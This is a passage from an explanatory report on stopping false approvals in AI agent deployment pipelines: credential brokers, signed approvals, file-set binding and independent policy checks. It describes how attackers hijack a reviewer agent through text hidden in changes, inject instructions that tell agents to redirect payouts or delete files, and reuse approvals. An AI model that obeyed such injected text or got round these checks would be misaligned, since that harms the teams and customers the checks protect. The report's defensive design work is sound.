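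Where the evidence is kept also matters. Kodathala and colleagues define independence by what the agent can reach. A passkey (a cryptographic login credential stored on a device) can give independent confirmation if it is on a person's phone, but not if it is on the agent's own machine. A test report in a folder that R can edit is only as trustworthy as R.

Repeating a claim doesn't give it independent support. Louck proposes that an agent should act on untrusted information only if the user freshly authorises that specific action or at least two independent trusted sources support it. Louck requires two sources because an attacker may have compromised one. An internal registry and a confirmation from a bank would count as two sources, but two copies of the same web page would not.

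An attacker may still control evidence that R can't. For example, a contributor who writes both the change and its tests can make sure that the tests pass, even though R can't determine the results. A second reviewer with no connection to R may still believe the same misleading description. The value of a second check therefore also depends on how often it fails on the same changes as R.

### How much a second check helps

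Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an honest R passes 5% of malicious changes. Suppose also that an attacker controls R 1% of the time, and that R then passes all of them. The share of malicious changes that pass is

0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0595, or 5.95%.

Honest mistakes account for 4.95 percentage points and compromise for the remaining 1. Making R better at finding malicious code can reduce only the honest mistakes, so 1% would still pass even if an honest R never made one.

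Now suppose D releases a change only if a second check also passes it.

| Second check | Calculation | Malicious changes that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.95% |
| Misses 5%, independently of R | 5.95% × 0.05 | about 0.3% |
| Misses half of what R missed | 5.95% × 0.5 | about 3% |
| Misses everything R missed | 5.95% × 1 | 5.95% |

A second check that misses 5% of all malicious changes would reduce the number that pass by a factor of twenty if its misses were independent of R's, but would only halve it if the check missed half of what R missed. Testing the second check on its own might not reveal this overlap, so the team would have to run both checks on the same set of malicious changes. Some overlap is likely if both are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from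 the same developer.

These averages assume that malicious changes arrive equally often whether or not an attacker controls R. But an attacker can wait until they control R before submitting any malicious changes. R then stops none of them, so the 5% miss rate the team measured when R was honest does not apply.

Any remaining protection comes from the second check, and its strength depends on how the attacker gained control of R. If they stole R's signing key, an independent second check is unaffected and still misses only 5% of malicious changes. If they controlled R through text hidden in the change, and the same text works on the second check, every malicious change passes.

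Even a 5% miss rate gives limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker who submits 20 different malicious changes has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. So when the second check refuses a change that R approved, the team should find out why R approved it before letting the contributor try again.

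## First view: give the deployment agent no standing authority

Supporters of capabilities think the team makes its mistake before any approval arrives, when it gives D production credentials that work at all times. An attacker then only has to get D to use them. They think D should hold no production rights while it waits for work. The right to release change C should come with the request to release it, cover only that release and expire soon afterwards.

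### Joining the name to the permission

Hardy proposed giving Tymshare's compiler two capabilities, one from the staff for the statistics file and one from the customer for the debugging output's destination. The compiler would use each for its own purpose and would need neither file names nor a home files license. A customer without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it, so the compiler could not overwrite the file on that customer's behalf.

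Most operating systems use access control lists instead. Each resource has a list of who may use it, and a program asks for the resource by name. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argue that this makes confused deputies hard to avoid, because the name and the permission reach the deputy separately. At Tymshare the customer supplied the name of the billing file, the staff supplied the permission to write to it, and the compiler combined them. With a capability, anyone who names a resource to the deputy has to hand over the permission too. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority".

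They compare ambient authority to a building whose doors have no keys and open when an authorised person walks up. Someone who carries keys has to choose one and can keep track of what each is for. But they concede that keys don't guarantee safety, since a deputy that tries every key until one works can still be confused. A deployment agent that kept its tokens and tried each in turn would have this weakness.

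A permission is also not a capability just because it is narrow. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (Miller, 2026), a mailing list thread, Alan Karp defines a confused deputy as one that applies its own permissions to something another party has named. He adds that giving programs the fewest permissions they need solves other problems, but not this one. By that definition, cutting D's permissions from forty services to one reduces the possible damage, but D is still a confused deputy if an attacker chooses what it releases to that service.

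### How a broker would release change C

Cloud services generally decide whether to allow a request by checking which account sent it, so a team can't simply hand D a capability of Hardy's kind. The nearest practical substitute is a credential broker, a service that keeps the powerful credentials itself and issues weaker, short-lived ones on request. If C is an update to a customer portal, the release could work like this:

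1. The contributor proposes C. D has no production credential, and the production servers refuse any change that arrives without one from the broker.
2. R reviews C and sends the broker an approval that identifies C, the portal and the production environment.
3. D asks the broker for permission to release C. The broker looks for a matching, unused approval.
4. The broker issues a credential that lets D release C to the portal within the next few minutes, and marks the approval as used.
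5. D makes the release. If it needs another agent to restart the portal, it obtains a narrower credential for that agent, which allows the restart and nothing else.
6. The credentials expire.

In step 5, the right can shrink at a handover but can't grow. One way to ensure this is to write the restrictions into the token and have the broker sign them with a secret key. Deleting a restriction then invalidates the signature. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a proposal for agent capabilities from the security company Semgrep, gives an example in which an agent may read a folder of quarterly reports until 13:00 and passes a second agent the right to read one of them until 12:30. If that report contains an injected instruction to delete files, the second agent may try to obey, but the file server will reject the request.

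This arrangement helps with several kinds of false approval. A forged comment that reads "approved" gives D no credential. D can't reuse a March approval in June to restore an old version of the portal if the broker has already marked that approval as used. A restriction such as "staging only" is part of the credential, so it still applies if a coordinating agent leaves it out of a summary.

Miller and colleagues also answer the objection that capabilities can't be revoked. The owner of a resource can give out access to a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the resource, and switch the forwarder off later. If a team withdrew an approval partway through a release, it could use a forwarder to stop D.

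A broker is a target because it holds many powerful credentials. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, describes a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, which many companies use to route requests to AI models and which stores their access keys. The attackers collected credentials affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. Hartman's broker therefore has two parts. One decides whether to grant a request but holds no credentials, and the other issues credentials but acts only on signed approvals from the first. In his example, an agent that wants to read monitoring data gets a token that allows only that and lasts 60 seconds. An attacker who hijacks the agent at that point can't reach its database or its messaging account, because the broker has not yet issued credentials for them.

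*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a broker for changes to production, tested on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and on Kubernetes, a system for running containers. The broker typically added 28 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 137 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change, which hardly matters for a software release. It also blocked all 1,000 test cases of each of nine faults and attacks, including reused approvals and requests that didn't match their approval.

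The design has practical limits. The Kubernetes credentials lasted 60 seconds, but the AWS minimum was 900, so an AWS credential for a two-minute release keeps working for another thirteen minutes. Some cloud services can't restrict every detail of a request, so teams using them have to run a proxy that inspects each request. If the broker fails, no agent can release anything. Production must also refuse all other credentials, because one forgotten key in D's configuration would let D bypass the broker. Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to older access controls sometimes lost more from the combined drawbacks than they gained, and a broker on top of a cloud provider's access lists is such a mixture.

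### How far current systems support this

A team that uses a standard agent framework would have to add most of this itself. *Delegation Without Trust* checks four widely used systems against eight requirements, such as narrowing rights each time one agent delegates to another and making access decisions outside the model. The agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none by default. The Model Context Protocol met one fully, by using short-lived tokens, and five partly, but it had no mechanism for narrowing rights during delegation.

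The researchers ran only LangGraph, using a scripted agent in place of a model. They inspected the code or read the specification for the others. None of the three frameworks is presented as controlling access, so the finding applies to developers who add no access controls of their own, and there may be many of them. The paper cites a survey of 7,973 online Model Context Protocol servers in which more than 40% offered tools without checking who was calling.

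The researchers also compared nine existing standards and tools for identity and delegation. None met all eight requirements, and none fully met the requirement for prompt revocation of rights or the one for a complete log that reveals tampering. They also found no standard for combining these tools when agents delegate to each other. Surapani and colleagues likewise conclude that no type of credential is enough by itself. Some tokens work only for a holder who also has a certain secret key, so a stolen copy is useless, but they can't establish that the holder is using them for an authorised purpose.

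Work on combining these tools is at an early stage. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found only two papers on how coding agents obtain and delegate credentials. Hartman submitted his design, *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (2026), to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, but only as an individual draft set to expire on 30 September 2026. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026), also a draft, proposes another way to combine existing mechanisms.

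*Delegation Without Trust* tests whether a combination would work, using a broker written in about 160 lines of code. The test simulated a system with 8,100 possible actions and compromised one subordinate agent in each of 2,000 random scenarios. The compromised agent could take all 8,100 actions when all agents shared one broad credential, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. Those were the actions in its assigned task, so the result confirms that the broker enforced its limits but doesn't show how tight a real team could make them. The paper comes from two researchers at VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

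Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested narrow credentials with real models, though only five small ones. The models worked on tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments, and read material that contained an attacker's instructions. Whenever a model requested an action, Hagverdiyev submitted the same request under a broad credential and under credentials restricted to the task. After reading the attacker's text, the models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. Of these, 1,649 succeeded under the broad credential and none succeeded under the narrow ones, which blocked no permitted requests.

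A correctly enforced restriction should produce that zero. The models were misled equally often in both conditions, because the credential affected only what happened to their requests. Hagverdiyev also points out that a narrow credential can't prevent misuse of a permitted action on a permitted resource. In an earlier trial, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice, and its credential allowed both. A false approval leads to this kind of misuse, since D has permission to release software to the portal and the problem is what the software does.

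### What capabilities can and cannot prevent

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, prove that capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy attack. They designed a small programming language in which each piece of code runs with a set level of authority, and let an attacker write one of the pieces. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for each memory location the attacker wants to change, at least one of these conditions holds:

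- the location ends up with the same value whatever code the attacker writes;
- the attacker could have written the final value there without the deputy.

Capabilities stop the Tymshare attack in this language. The attacker would have to pass the compiler a capability for the billing file, and the language's rules prevent the attacker from obtaining one. They don't stop an attack on a deputy that runs this line:

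if a then h := 41 else h := 42

Here *a* is a true-or-false value that the attacker can change, and *h* is a location that only the deputy can write to. The attacker never names *h* or touches a capability, but still decides whether the deputy writes 41 or 42.

D works in much the same way if *a* is the approval and *h* is the version of the portal in production. An attacker who can set the approval to "true" gets the new version released, even if D uses a genuine capability for the portal and uses it only for its intended purpose.

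Rajani and colleagues then prove that capabilities do prevent all such attacks if no deputy starts with, or finds in memory, a capability for a protected location that the attacker couldn't write to directly. They call this restriction extremely strong. A deployment pipeline can't meet it, because some program has to change production, which contributors have no right to do. If the credentials move from D to a broker, the broker becomes that program, and it also acts on a true-or-false approval.

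They also study a stronger defence called provenance tracking, which labels every value according to the least trusted source that influenced it, including sources that only affected which branch of an "if" the program took. It then blocks any write to a protected location if the label is too low. For any program written in their language, this prevents every confused deputy attack, although it also blocks some harmless programs.

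In the release pipeline, full tracking would block every release, because an untrusted contributor wrote C. The team would have to mark the release as "endorsed", the researchers' term for a step in which a program deliberately acts for somebody less trusted. Their definition of an attack excludes endorsed steps, so the proof doesn't cover them. R's job is to decide when to endorse a change, so the theorem offers no protection if R decides wrongly or an attacker decides for it.

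### When a compromised reviewer can release the credential

The main objection to a broker is that if it issues credentials on R's approval alone, an attacker who controls R can get one issued for a malicious change.

Hartman writes that an attacker who compromises the deciding part of his broker gets no credentials. The attacker can't copy them directly, but if R is the deciding part, the attacker can sign an approval for their own change, and the issuing part will give D a valid credential to release it. He and Yu state explicitly that their security proof assumes the key used to sign approvals is safe, and that it covers whether the broker enforces an approval, not whether the approved change is harmless. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports a related formal result, that one unverifiable agent in a chain of delegation undermines verification for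 every agent after it.

Supporters of this view can reply that the attacker gains only one narrow right. This benefit is smaller than it first appears, because if D does only what the approval allows, it makes the same malicious release with a narrow credential as with a broad one. The narrow credential helps when the attacker tries to go further, for example by adding text to the approval that tells D to open a firewall or delete the backups. D might be able to do both with standing production credentials, but it can do neither with a credential for one release to the portal, however persuasive the text is.

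The limit applies to each approval, so an attacker who keeps control of R can request more credentials. If the team runs 40 services, R can approve a malicious change to each, and the broker will issue 40 narrow credentials. If the broker capped releases at two an hour, reaching all 40 would take about 20 hours, which would give staff some time to notice. The broker could also apply a policy check that doesn't depend on R.

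But one release may be enough for a serious attack. New code in the portal runs with the portal's permissions, which may include access to every customer's records, and it keeps running after D's credential expires. In the Binance theft, large transfers left the wallets within four minutes, less than a third of the shortest credential lifetime on AWS. To limit the damage from a false approval, the team therefore has to restrict what each service can do, as well as what D can do during a release.

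## Second view: sign each approval and bind it to what will run

A credential broker can match an approval to a request only if the approval identifies exactly what it covers. Supporters of signed approvals want R to produce a record that software can check field by field, and they want any release that fails a check to stop.

Supporters of this view also think access rules are not enough. SLSA, a specification for protecting software on its way from source code to users, advises against treating whatever reaches production as reviewed just because permissions are set to block unreviewed changes. It says such configurations are almost impossible to get right and keep right, because of problems such as excess permissions, mistakes and confused deputies. SLSA keeps access control but also requires an attestation, which is an authenticated statement, usually signed, about a particular piece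 of software.

### What a signed approval contains

Suppose R approves change C for release to the customer portal. R fills in the fields below and signs them together.

| Field | What D compares it with | False approval it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the change | A digest D computes from the files it is about to release | An approval of an earlier version, of another change, or of files that somebody has since altered |
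| Target | The service and environment D is about to change | A staging approval presented for production |
| Decision and conditions | The team's rules and the state of the system | A refusal presented as an approval, or an approval whose conditions the release doesn't meet |
| Approver's identity | The team's list of who may approve changes to this service | An approval from an agent that has a valid key but no right to approve |
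| One-time number | The numbers of approvals D has already used | A second use of the same approval |
| Expiry | The current time | An old approval that nobody used while it was current |
| Signature | R's public key | A forgery, or a genuine approval that somebody has edited |

The signature covers all the other fields, so a coordinating agent can't remove a condition from the record without invalidating the signature. The agent can still write a summary that omits the condition, but D ignores summaries and reads the signed record.

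The one-time number and the expiry both help prevent R's March approval to return the portal to version 7 from being reused in June. The digest can't help, because version 7 contains the same files in June as it did in March. If the team used the approval in March, D finds the approval's number on the list of used numbers. If nobody used it, the number isn't on the list, but the approval has expired. The expiry also keeps the list short, since D can delete a number once its approval has expired.

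A signature check works only if both programs write the record in exactly the same way, because two programs could put the same fields in a different order and get different digests. A Microsoft design that Kodathala and colleagues describe avoids this by using a published standard for writing data in one fixed form. The design also uses up each approval when the action runs, refuses the action if validation fails, and doesn't accept a language model's output where the rules require a person's approval. The IETF draft *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes a record that an outside party could check without relying on the agent or the company operating it.

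A deceived or compromised reviewer can still issue a false approval that passes all of these checks.

### How the deployment agent checks an approval

SLSA defines a record called a verification summary, in which a trusted party states that a piece of software passed or failed its checks. R's approval is much the same kind of record, so D can follow SLSA's steps for checking one, with additions for the conditions, the expiry and the one-time number:

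1. D checks the signature with a public key that the team installed in advance. A key that came with the approval would be no use, because a forger could send their own.
2. D fetches the files, computes their digest and compares it with the one in the approval.
3. D checks that the record is a review decision and not some other signed statement, such as a test report.
4. D checks that the key belongs to the approver named in the record. The team may trust both R and the test server, but the test server's key must not be able to sign R's approvals.
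5. D checks that the target is the portal in production.
6. D checks that R approved the change, that the review was as thorough as the team requires for production, and that the release meets any conditions.
7. D checks that the approval has not expired and that its number is unused, then marks the number as used.
8. D releases the same copy of the files that it checked in step 2. If it fetched them again by name, somebody could have changed them in between.

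SLSA's record has an optional field for the time of verification but no expiry or one-time number. That suits a software package, which thousands of customers may install after a single verification. A production release needs an expiry and a one-time number because it may be safe only once or only for a limited time.

Ordinary code can make all of these comparisons, and it is safer than D's language model, which might accept a persuasive explanation for a digest that doesn't match. The checks are also safer outside D, in the credential broker or the production system, because an attacker who hijacks D could skip checks that run inside it.

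### How software supply chains do this

Much of this already exists for the software supply chain, the steps that turn source code into a running program. in-toto, a framework for securing those steps, provides a general format for attestations. SLSA recommends that format and specifies what an attestation must contain for each level of security.

Version 1.0 of the in-toto specification dates from June 2023, according to SecurityBrief US, and in-toto's *Specifications* lists it as the stable version. The attestation format has its own version numbers. Its version 1.2.0 adds a record type for a simple verification result, according to the release notes reproduced in GitLab's *Go*, a software update notice. SLSA is also at version 1.2, which adds rules for how a team manages and reviews source code. SLSA (2025) published the last draft of that version for comment in November 2025.

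R usually reviews source code, but D may release a package that a build server made from it. The source and the package have different digests, so D can't match R's approval to the package directly. Under SLSA's older rules, which cover building software, the build server can sign a statement that it made this package from that version of the source. D then checks that the statement matches the package and that R's approval matches the source.

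Attackers have exploited the steps between source and package. In the SolarWinds attack, they compromised the build platform and inserted malicious behaviour during each build. In the Codecov attack, they used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to where users downloaded the software. According to SLSA, a build record would have exposed the Codecov file, because the file did not come from the expected build. But the SolarWinds attackers controlled the platform that would have written the record. SLSA's highest build level therefore requires a hardened platform that keeps the signing key away from user-defined build steps.

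The production system can also refuse software that arrives without a valid record. lmodel's *Slot*, a reference page for the SLSA format, lists Gatekeeper and Kyverno as programs that can check verification summaries at "admission", when a group of servers receives a request to run new software. With this check, a hijacked D could still request an unapproved release, but the production system would refuse to run it.

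Teams have to be careful about which statement they check. ManKier's *gh-attestation-verify* documents a GitHub command that verifies attestations and by default expects a record of how a package was built. A team that uses the default will not learn whether R approved the change. OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of conference slides, lists forged packages and mismatches between source and package among the problems these checks catch well, and malicious source code that went through a proper build among those they don't solve alone.

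SLSA's new *Source* requirements resemble the fields of R's approval. A review applies to the final version of a change, so anything the contributor adds during the review needs review too. It also applies to one context, such as a particular branch of a repository, so moving reviewed code elsewhere requires another review.

SLSA's highest source level requires two trusted people, who must be human, to agree to each change. R would be a "trusted robot", which SLSA defines as one whose identity and code no single person can influence. A team can exempt a robot from a rule, for example by letting it merge unreviewed changes, but the robot's approval doesn't count as one of the two required approvals. The definition of a trusted robot also fits an AI reviewer poorly, because a contributor can influence R's decisions through the text of a change without touching R's code.

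TODO Group (2026) describes OpenFab, an agent pipeline that combines these tools. It turns a written request into a specification, produces the code, runs checks and signs a record of how it made the result. A set number of human approvers must also agree before a merge, and the pipeline keeps their approvals as evidence.

### When the approved file stays the same

A digest detects changes only in the files it covers. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) studies approvals that cover too few files. In the main example, a reviewer approves deploy.yml, a workflow file that lists commands for an automation service to run. One command uses Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from descriptions in text files. These text files load another file that sets the permissions of the deployed software.

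The checker stores the digest of deploy.yml. Before the release, an attacker edits the permissions file to let the software write to a storage area. The digest of deploy.yml still matches when the checker recomputes it, so the release goes ahead with permissions that nobody approved. The attacker needs only ordinary write access to the permissions file. They don't have to forge an approval or mislead an agent, because the pipeline reuses a genuine approval for a changed release.

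Hossen reproduced this on local copies of files from two public repositories. In the first, an edit gave write access to a role that previously could only read. In the second, a policy program decided how many people must approve a change, using numbers from a separate settings file. A one-line edit to the settings lowered the requirement for high-risk changes from one person to none. A check on the approved file accepted both edits, while a check on all the files involved rejected both.

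Approvals of commands have a similar weakness. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested a token that ties an approval to seven details, including the agent, the session, the tool and the exact arguments. The token stopped a different agent or session from using the approval, but it gave little protection when the command stayed the same and its effects changed. In one test, a developer had approved a command that saves work to a repository. In 9 of 20 runs with no attacker, a script that runs automatically before each save added edits the developer had not meant to include.

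Hossen defines precisely what an approval should cover. The authority set, A, contains every file in the repository that the release reads because of its configuration, including the file shown to the reviewer. Let S be the set of files whose contents the approval fixes.

- The binding is sound if S contains every file in A. No file that the release reads can then change without invalidating the approval.
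- The binding is exact if S equals A. The approval then also survives changes to files that the release doesn't read.

Some tools load every file in a directory. A sound binding for such a tool has to cover the list of files as well as their contents, because otherwise an attacker could add a file without changing any existing one.

To see how often this matters, Hossen examined 20 public repositories, each with one file that a reviewer might be asked to approve. The authority sets ranged from 2 to 44 files, with a median of 5. Of the repositories' 5,251 relevant commits (saved snapshots of a project), 542 changed at least one file in the authority set. In 296 of those 542 (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same, so a check on that file alone would have missed the change. These were ordinary changes by developers.

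Hossen searched for projects in which the approved file relies on others, so the 54.6% figure doesn't describe repositories in general. A single repository also supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Results varied widely by type of project. In repositories where a workflow generator produces the other files, the approved file stayed the same in only 1 of 24 relevant commits. In repositories where separate files determine what a release deploys, it stayed the same in 145 of 184. The second type is closer to D's work, although most of the commits of that type came from the repository that supplied 130.

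### One file, a set of files or a whole commit

The team can bind an approval to the file R was shown, to the set of files the release reads, or to a complete commit. The table compares these three options using Hossen's definitions and counts.

| The approval covers | Is it sound? | When does it lapse? | Effect over 5,251 commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approved file | Only if the release reads no other file | When that file changes | 246 renewals, with 296 relevant changes missed |
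| The files the release reads | Yes, if the list is complete | When any of them changes | 542 renewals, about one commit in ten |
| The whole commit | Yes | At the next commit, whatever it changes | A renewal at every commit |

For a single release such as C, binding the approval to the whole commit is the best choice, because the approval doesn't need to outlast the release and nobody has to work out which files matter. Hossen also recommends this wherever a team can run exactly the commit it approved. However, R may have to review again when somebody else's change goes in first. In Git, each commit's identifier depends on the commits before it, so combining C with the other change produces a new commit that R has not approved. The extra review is useful because two changes that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

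Binding to a set of files is better for a standing approval, such as permission for D to run the portal's deployment workflow whenever needed. An approval of one commit would lapse almost immediately, while one of the authority set would have stayed in force through 4,709 of the 5,251 commits and lapsed only when a relevant file changed.

A set of files needs its own approval, even when each file has been approved. *Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) describes a research release that passed every automated check on its parts. The report gave a score of 100, but the underlying record supported a score of 60 and a failed certificate. Under Liu's proposed rules, approval of one file can't authorise a whole release, and changing the contents after the team has frozen them cancels any approval whose digest no longer matches.

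Even a whole commit covers only what is in the repository. A release may also download packages, run on a prepared server image and depend on live cloud settings. Hossen leaves these to other controls, such as fixing the exact version of each outside component.

### Who should list the files

Listing the authority set is harder than computing its digest. Hossen drafted lists for 30 candidate files and checked every reference by hand. Only 8 lists needed no changes. Hossen corrected 12 and excluded the other 10 files, 7 of them because their lists could not be completed.

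Coding agents seem well suited to this work, since they can read the whole repository. In June 2026, Hossen gave four tasks to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each task, the agent had to decide which files the approval should cover and compute a digest of them. Each agent did each task eight times. Hossen excluded two runs in which an agent had read a folder containing a reference list, leaving 62.

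The digest was correct in 61 of the 62 runs, and in 59 the agent covered every file it should have. The coverage was exact in only 24 runs. In most of the others the agent covered too much, often a whole directory, which is safe but leads to unnecessary renewals.

The choice of files also varied between runs on the same task. Sixteen runs on a Terraform deployment produced five different sets of files, four of them from Claude Code. Two of Claude Code's records covered five workflow files and none of the 42 Terraform files, although Claude Code noted in its summaries that the workflow used Terraform. A checker that relied on either record would have accepted any change to the Terraform files, including changes to permissions. It could not have detected the omission, because both records had the right format and their digests matched the files they covered.

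The experiment had only four tasks, and Codex ran with its reasoning effort set to none, so newer or better configured agents may omit fewer files. But a checker still couldn't tell from a record whether its file list was complete. If R supplied the list, an attacker who had compromised or deceived R could leave out the file they planned to edit later.

Hossen therefore recommends that the checker compute the digest itself and get the list from a source it can verify. One such source is the deployment tool. Terraform, for example, can save a plan that contains the configuration behind it, and D can later carry out that same plan. The team can also keep a reviewed list in the repository and bind the approval to that list, or cover whole directories. Covering directories leads to more renewals and can still miss a necessary file. In two of the three tasks that involved several files, one such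 file was outside the main directories. An in-toto layout sets out the required steps and who may perform them, but somebody still has to decide which files belong to a step.

### Between approval and release

R might approve C at 10:00 and D might release it at 10:40. In those forty minutes, the files can change, the team can withdraw its approval, or another release can change the system R based its approval on. *HGC* (Majid, 2026) proposes rules for this period that treat approving an action and dispatching it (sending the request to the system that will carry it out) as separate steps.

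In Majid's design, a program called the host enforces the organisation's rules and keeps its records, while the agent can only propose actions. For C, the host would work as follows:

1. It fixes the exact request, including the files and the target, and gives it a unique key.
2. It obtains a decision on that request. If anybody changes the files or the target, the host treats the result as a new request that needs a new decision.
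3. If the decision is to allow the release, the host records a right to send the request once.
4. Just before sending, it checks again that the approval is still valid and that no unresolved action stands in the way.
5. It marks the right as used, in storage that survives a crash.
6. It sends the request and never sends anything with that key again.

If the host sent the request before marking the right as used, a crash between the two steps would leave the right marked as unused, and the host would send the request again when it restarted. If the host marks the right first, a crash may prevent a release but can't cause a second one.

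*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a similar one-use right that also depends on the state of the system. Suppose R approves C assuming the portal's database has a certain structure, and another release then changes that structure. The approval no longer matches the state of the system, so D can't use it. If two copies of D try to make the same release, only the first to claim the right can proceed.

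A lost reply is harder to deal with. If the connection times out after the host sends the request, the release may or may not have happened. Under Majid's rules, the host records the outcome as unknown and blocks any release that might conflict with it until the deployment system provides evidence, such as which version of the portal is now running. D therefore can't fetch newer files an hour later and try again on the old approval. An authorised person may let specified work continue in the meantime, but can't restore the used right.

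These rules limit how often the host sends a request, but production could still process one request twice. They also protect only actions that go through the host, so D could bypass them with a spare credential in its configuration, as it could bypass a broker. Majid has published the design without an implementation or measurements, so it is unclear how often it would delay legitimate releases. By default, an unknown outcome blocks every other controlled action in the same piece of work, so one lost reply during an urgent security fix could hold up the rest of the fix until somebody checks what happened.

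## Third view: check permission again without the reviewer

Digests, expiry times and one-time numbers can establish that R approved exactly this release, but they don't help if an attacker controls R, because R then signs whatever the attacker wants. Supporters of an independent policy check therefore treat R's approval as advice. Just before D makes a release, a separate program decides whether the team's rules permit it, using only facts that R can't influence. The release goes ahead if R has approved it and the rules allow it.

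This view draws on complete mediation and separation of privilege, two security principles described in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Complete mediation means that a system checks that every access to every object is authorised. Saltzer and Schroeder add that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because somebody's authority may have changed since. A deployment agent that acts on an approval alone is relying on a remembered result that another program produced.

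Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock requiring two keys is safer than a lock requiring one, provided that different people or programs hold the keys. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. In the release pipeline, R would hold one key and the policy check would hold the other.

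Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that information can help an agent make a decision without giving it any new authority. In their example, an assistant may send a report to one contact at a partner company. It can use a trusted directory to find out that this contact is Alice. If a document asks for a copy to go to Bob, the assistant still may not send him one, because nobody gave the document the authority to add recipients. Restricting a source to "yes" or "no" isn't enough protection, since a single "yes" can release confidential data. They argue that a "yes" counts only if its source has the right to decide. Supporters of an independent check go further, accepting that R has the right to approve changes but not letting its "yes" settle whether a release is permitted.

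### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

A team can control which tools an agent has without controlling what the agent does with them. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) calls the first "capability gating". Here "capability" means only that a tool is available, not Hardy's unforgeable token.

Suppose a company gives a payment agent a tool for issuing refunds. The agent can now issue refunds, but each call still needs authorisation to settle whether it may refund this amount to this account. A format check can reject an account number with a missing digit, but it would accept an attacker's correctly formatted account number. Similarly, giving D a release tool doesn't settle whether it may put version 8 of the portal into production this afternoon.

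In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three agent frameworks: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools to expose. By default, none of them checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses calls that don't match.

LangChain looks up the tool named in the model's output, usually checks the format of the input, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex does much the same, and if the tool doesn't exist, it reports this to the model but doesn't treat it as a security event. Stripe's toolkit has a list of allowed actions and can use an access key with restricted permissions, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount, currency or customer the model's output contains. To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output with an instruction to redirect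 a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain made the change in a mock payment system.

The audit covers defaults, but developers can add their own checks. Stripe's servers may also apply checks that aren't in the public code. Some cloud providers offer this kind of check as a separate product. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a service that intercepts each request from an agent to a tool and compares it with rules stored outside the agent's code. According to AWS, the rules can test values in the request, such as amounts and regions.

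### How ScopeGate decides

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote ScopeGate, a program that sits between a model and its tools and decides on each call without using a language model. It takes these steps in order:

1. **Scope.** ScopeGate refuses the call if the policy doesn't list the tool.
2. **Authorisation.** The policy can list the permitted values for an argument, such as the accounts that may receive payouts. ScopeGate refuses any other value.
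3. **Money.** For a payment or refund, ScopeGate refuses the call unless the amount is a finite number between zero and a set ceiling.
4. **Repeats.** Some tools need an identifier for each operation, so that a retry doesn't make the same payment twice. ScopeGate refuses a call to such a tool if the identifier is missing.
5. **Default.** ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every step. If an error occurs at any point, it refuses.

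The last step follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless it finds a reason to allow it. A mistake in such a system tends to block legitimate work, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions tends to allow an action that should have been blocked, which may go unnoticed.

The attacker must also be unable to influence the policy. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of it come from a model's output, even indirectly or while staff are drafting it, because an injected instruction could otherwise add the attacker's account to the permitted list. AWS lets teams write rules in ordinary language and automatically converts them into its policy language. If a language model does the conversion, the resulting rules don't meet this strict condition.

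In tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, which included invisible characters, lookalike letters and values of the wrong type. The tests had exposed a flaw in an earlier prototype, which rejected an amount only if it exceeded a ceiling. The special value NaN ("not a number") never counts as greater than a ceiling, so the prototype let it through. The corrected version accepts an amount only if it is within the permitted range, so it rejects NaN.

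Mellafe Zuvic then had a language model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds, and gave it the reason for each refusal so that it could adapt. All 29 of the model's unauthorised attempts failed. It also made two harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed, and nine malformed ones.

In a separate test, ScopeGate refused none of 10 harmless calls, but ten is too few to show that wrongful refusals are rare. If it wrongly refused a quarter of harmless calls, it would still allow all ten about 6% of the time. The attack results are also limited to one attacking model with 40 rounds and to tests by ScopeGate's own developer, mostly about payments.

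### Rules for a deployment

A team could adapt ScopeGate by replacing the rules about payments with rules about releases. The table gives an illustrative set for D.

| Rule | Where the check gets the facts | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Service:** D may release only the customer portal and the help pages | The release request and the team's list of services | A false approval for the billing system |
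| **Environment:** a version may enter production only if it has run on staging for a day | The staging system's own records | A version that skipped staging |
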